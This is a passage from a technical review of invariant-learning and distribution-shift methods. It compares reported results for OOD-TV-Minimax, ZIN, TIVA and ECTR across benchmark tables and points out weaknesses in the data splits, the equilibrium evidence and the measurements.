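The same method can also score very differently on what appears to be the same task. For ZIN on CelebA, Wang and colleagues report a mean accuracy of 71.6% and a worst-environment accuracy of 60.3% in the 2025 table, but 76.0% and 68.0% in the 2026 table. The 2026 scores are almost as high as the 76.1% and 69.0% that ZIN's learned-weight counterpart, OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ2, reached in 2025.

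A gap of this size could come from different tuning or from a different selection of photographs, and the scores alone don't show which, so they don't prove that the 2025 baseline was badly tuned. CelebA is a large collection of photographs, and the task's difficulty depends on how strongly the experimenter correlates smiling with gender in training and how that correlation changes in the test. The 2025 paper describes the correlation as deliberate but does not give its strength.

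The ranking on CelebA changes too. TIVA beat both OOD-TV-Minimax variants in 2025. In 2026 it scores 72.0% and 61.4%, while OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1 rises from 70.4% and 61.8% to 76.4% and 68.4%.

The 2026 house-price figures seem to be mean squared errors multiplied by 100, since IRM has 46.54 in 2026 and 0.4589 in 2025. On the original scale, OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1 has an error of 0.33 in 2026, compared with 0.26 in 2025. ZIN also has 0.33 in 2026, so OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1 no longer has an advantage over it. TIVA is slightly better than both, with an average error of 0.329 and a worst error of 0.45.

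Lai is an author of both papers, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Results often differ between the papers by more than the gains from learning the weight. A reader can therefore put some trust in comparisons within one table, where the methods presumably ran on the same data, but very little in comparisons across tables.

### How much the test data shift

The experiment on NICO, a collection of photographs of vehicles and animals in various contexts, did not test robustness to shifted data. Wang and colleagues put a random 80% of each context into the training set and the other 20% into the test set, and then removed the context labels. The test photographs therefore come from the same contexts as the training photographs, in the same proportions. On vehicles, learning the weight in the ℓ2 form substantially raised accuracy on this test set, from 71.8% to 78.7%.

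Wang and colleagues also use a milder version of Colored MNIST than Arjovsky and colleagues, who reversed the link between colour and label. It has all ten digits on red, green or blue backgrounds, and Wang and colleagues do not describe any change in colours between training and test. Accuracies are high, at 95.0% for ZIN, 95.1% for OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1 and 96.7% for the ℓ2 version.

The environment network listed for these two data sets ends in a single output followed by softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. With only one number in the list, its weight is always 1. If the table is taken literally, the network puts every photograph in the same environment, and the maximising player cannot separate them. The penalty would then only measure whether rescaling all the predictions could lower the pooled loss. The softmax may instead have run over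 a batch of photographs, or the table may have a misprint.

Landcover has a geographic shift, but its two test regions are about equally difficult. The gap between their scores, which is twice the gap between the mean and the worst score, is about 0.7 points for OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1 and at most 1.6 for any method. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods cope with a region that is much harder than the others. The table also includes scores for IRM and three other methods that need environment labels, but it doesn't specify what labels they were given. Wang and colleagues (2026) state that no true environment labels exist for this data set and leave those entries blank.

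The census task has a clearer shift. The models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and they train only on Black men and on women who are not Black. The test covers all four combinations of race and sex, including the two absent from training. OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1 reached 84.4% on average and 82.0% in the worst group, while a fixed weight gave 83.0% and 80.5%. The standard deviations are below one point, so the small gain is fairly reliable.

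### Training curves and missing measurements

Wang and colleagues also plot how training proceeds, which is the closest they come to testing for an equilibrium. In the simulation, the game between the two networks starts after 2,000 warm-up epochs (passes through the training data), which follow a schedule from ZIN. About 400 epochs later, the objective and the penalty term have levelled off, the gap between them (the training loss) is stable, and the parameters of both networks are changing little. On Colored MNIST, the curves settle after about 600 epochs with the ℓ1 penalty and 300 with the ℓ2 penalty.

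Small parameter changes are weak evidence of an equilibrium. On Colored MNIST, the weight network used the step lengths from Theorem 3, which shrink regardless of the network's behavior. For any p above 1, the 300th step is shorter than 1/300, even if the best response is still far away.

Adam, the optimiser in the simulation, causes a different problem because it moves a parameter by roughly one learning rate per step as long as the slope keeps the same sign, however small the slope is. The slope for the weight network's final bias stays positive while any variation remains. If λ were still rising steadily, one would therefore also expect the curve to flatten at a small positive value. Plotting λ itself would distinguish the two cases, but the published curves show only the product of λ and the variation, and this product can stay level while one factor rises and the other falls.

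Several other quantities are missing:

- **The best response of the weight network.** One could check condition 1 by comparing the trained λ with the largest weight that the bound on the parameters allows. The paper gives neither number.
- **The worst-case objective G.** Nobody can confirm by sampling that a large network minimises G. But a single model with a lower G would show that training had missed the equilibrium, and a few runs from different starting points could look for one.
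- **The training loss.** The result tables contain only test scores. The claim that the equilibrium balances training loss against performance on shifted data calls for a curve of one against the other, for example for several bounds on the weight.
- **A fixed weight of the same size.** Since the maximising player always gains from a higher λ, the learned weight may simply have ended up larger than the fixed one. A run of IRM with λ held at the final learned value would show whether adapting the weight matters, or only its size.

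The last of these matters most for interpreting the reported gains. A useful interaction between the two networks could explain all 46 wins, but baselines whose penalty was too weak could explain them equally well.

### Plain training and tail reweighting

Wang and colleagues (2026) include ERM in their experiments on five data sets and introduce a successor method, ECTR. It addresses a weakness of penalties computed from the average loss in each environment, which can hide rare or difficult examples. A third network, with parameters θ, assigns a weight to each example and is trained to increase the objective by emphasising examples with high losses. The weights add up to 1 within every environment, so a noisy environment does not gain influence over the others just because its examples are difficult. Both the training loss and the variation penalty use the reweighted examples.

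To keep θ from putting all the weight on the single worst example, the objective subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. For fixed losses, and ignoring the penalty, the best weight for an example with loss ℓ is proportional to exp(ℓ/β). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, β = 1 gives the second one 88% of the weight, and β = 10 gives it 55%. With a very large β, the result is close to the ordinary average.

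The following table gives the mean and worst results over three runs, with house-price errors divided by 100 to match the earlier scale.

| Data set | ERM | OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1 | OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1 | ECTR, labelled | ECTR, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 53.1 / 7.2 | 76.4 / 70.5 | 78.0 / 73.1 | 78.0 / 76.9 | 77.8 / 77.0 |
| CelebA | 69.6 / 49.0 | 79.0 / 74.9 | 76.4 / 68.4 | 78.5 / 75.3 | 77.3 / 73.2 |
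| Landcover | 59.1 / 58.4 | – | 65.0 / 63.7 | – | 64.6 / 63.8 |
| Census income | 82.2 / 79.6 | 84.1 / 82.2 | 83.5 / 81.2 | 84.5 / 82.3 | 84.6 / 82.2 |
| House prices | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.33 / 0.47 | 0.37 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.43 |

The methods differ most from plain training (ERM) in the simulation. A rule that used only the unstable features would average exactly 50%, and ERM does only slightly better. The differences are much smaller on the census data. For house prices, OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1 beats ERM by about one standard error, while IRM with a fixed weight, at 0.47, is slightly worse than ERM.

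ECTR improves the worst simulation score by about six points over OOD-TV-IRM-ℓ1, its best result in the table. The older methods have slightly higher means on CelebA and Landcover, so ECTR does not improve every average, although Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The large gain on NICO vehicles, from 72.9% to 84.2% without context labels, comes from the same kind of random split as before, so it is not evidence about new contexts.

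PACS is a better test of that, because the models train on three of its four picture styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and are tested on the fourth. ECTR without environment labels scored 85.1%, against 83.6% for OOD-TV-Minimax-ℓ1, 83.5% for group DRO and 81.5% for IRM. The standard deviations are about 1.5 points for the first three. The comparison leaves out ERM, an important omission because ERM ranked well above IRMv1 in Chen and colleagues' tests on realistic shifts.

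ECTR also changes the min-max game. The main text no longer refers to a semi-Nash equilibrium, and Wang and colleagues leave the stability of training to future work. When the environments are known, the old definition still fits if the networks θ and Ψ together count as the maximising player. However, the divergence term penalises extreme example weights, so the best response for θ is a compromise, while there is still no penalty on Ψ for raising λ as far as it can.

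Definition 1 no longer fits when the environments are inferred, because it requires a single objective that one side minimises and the other maximises. The network that assigns examples to environments maximises only the variation penalty, while the other players compete over the full objective, which includes a training loss that also depends on those assignments. A new assignment can therefore raise the penalty while lowering the full objective.

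ECTR penalizes the average size of the slopes without squaring it, a smaller change that may affect the solution more. In the one-feature example with equal example weights, the best coefficient is 0.7 for fixed penalty weights between 1 and 4.5 and exactly 0 above 4.5. With the squared penalty, the jump comes at a weight of about 32, and no finite weight removes the feature completely.
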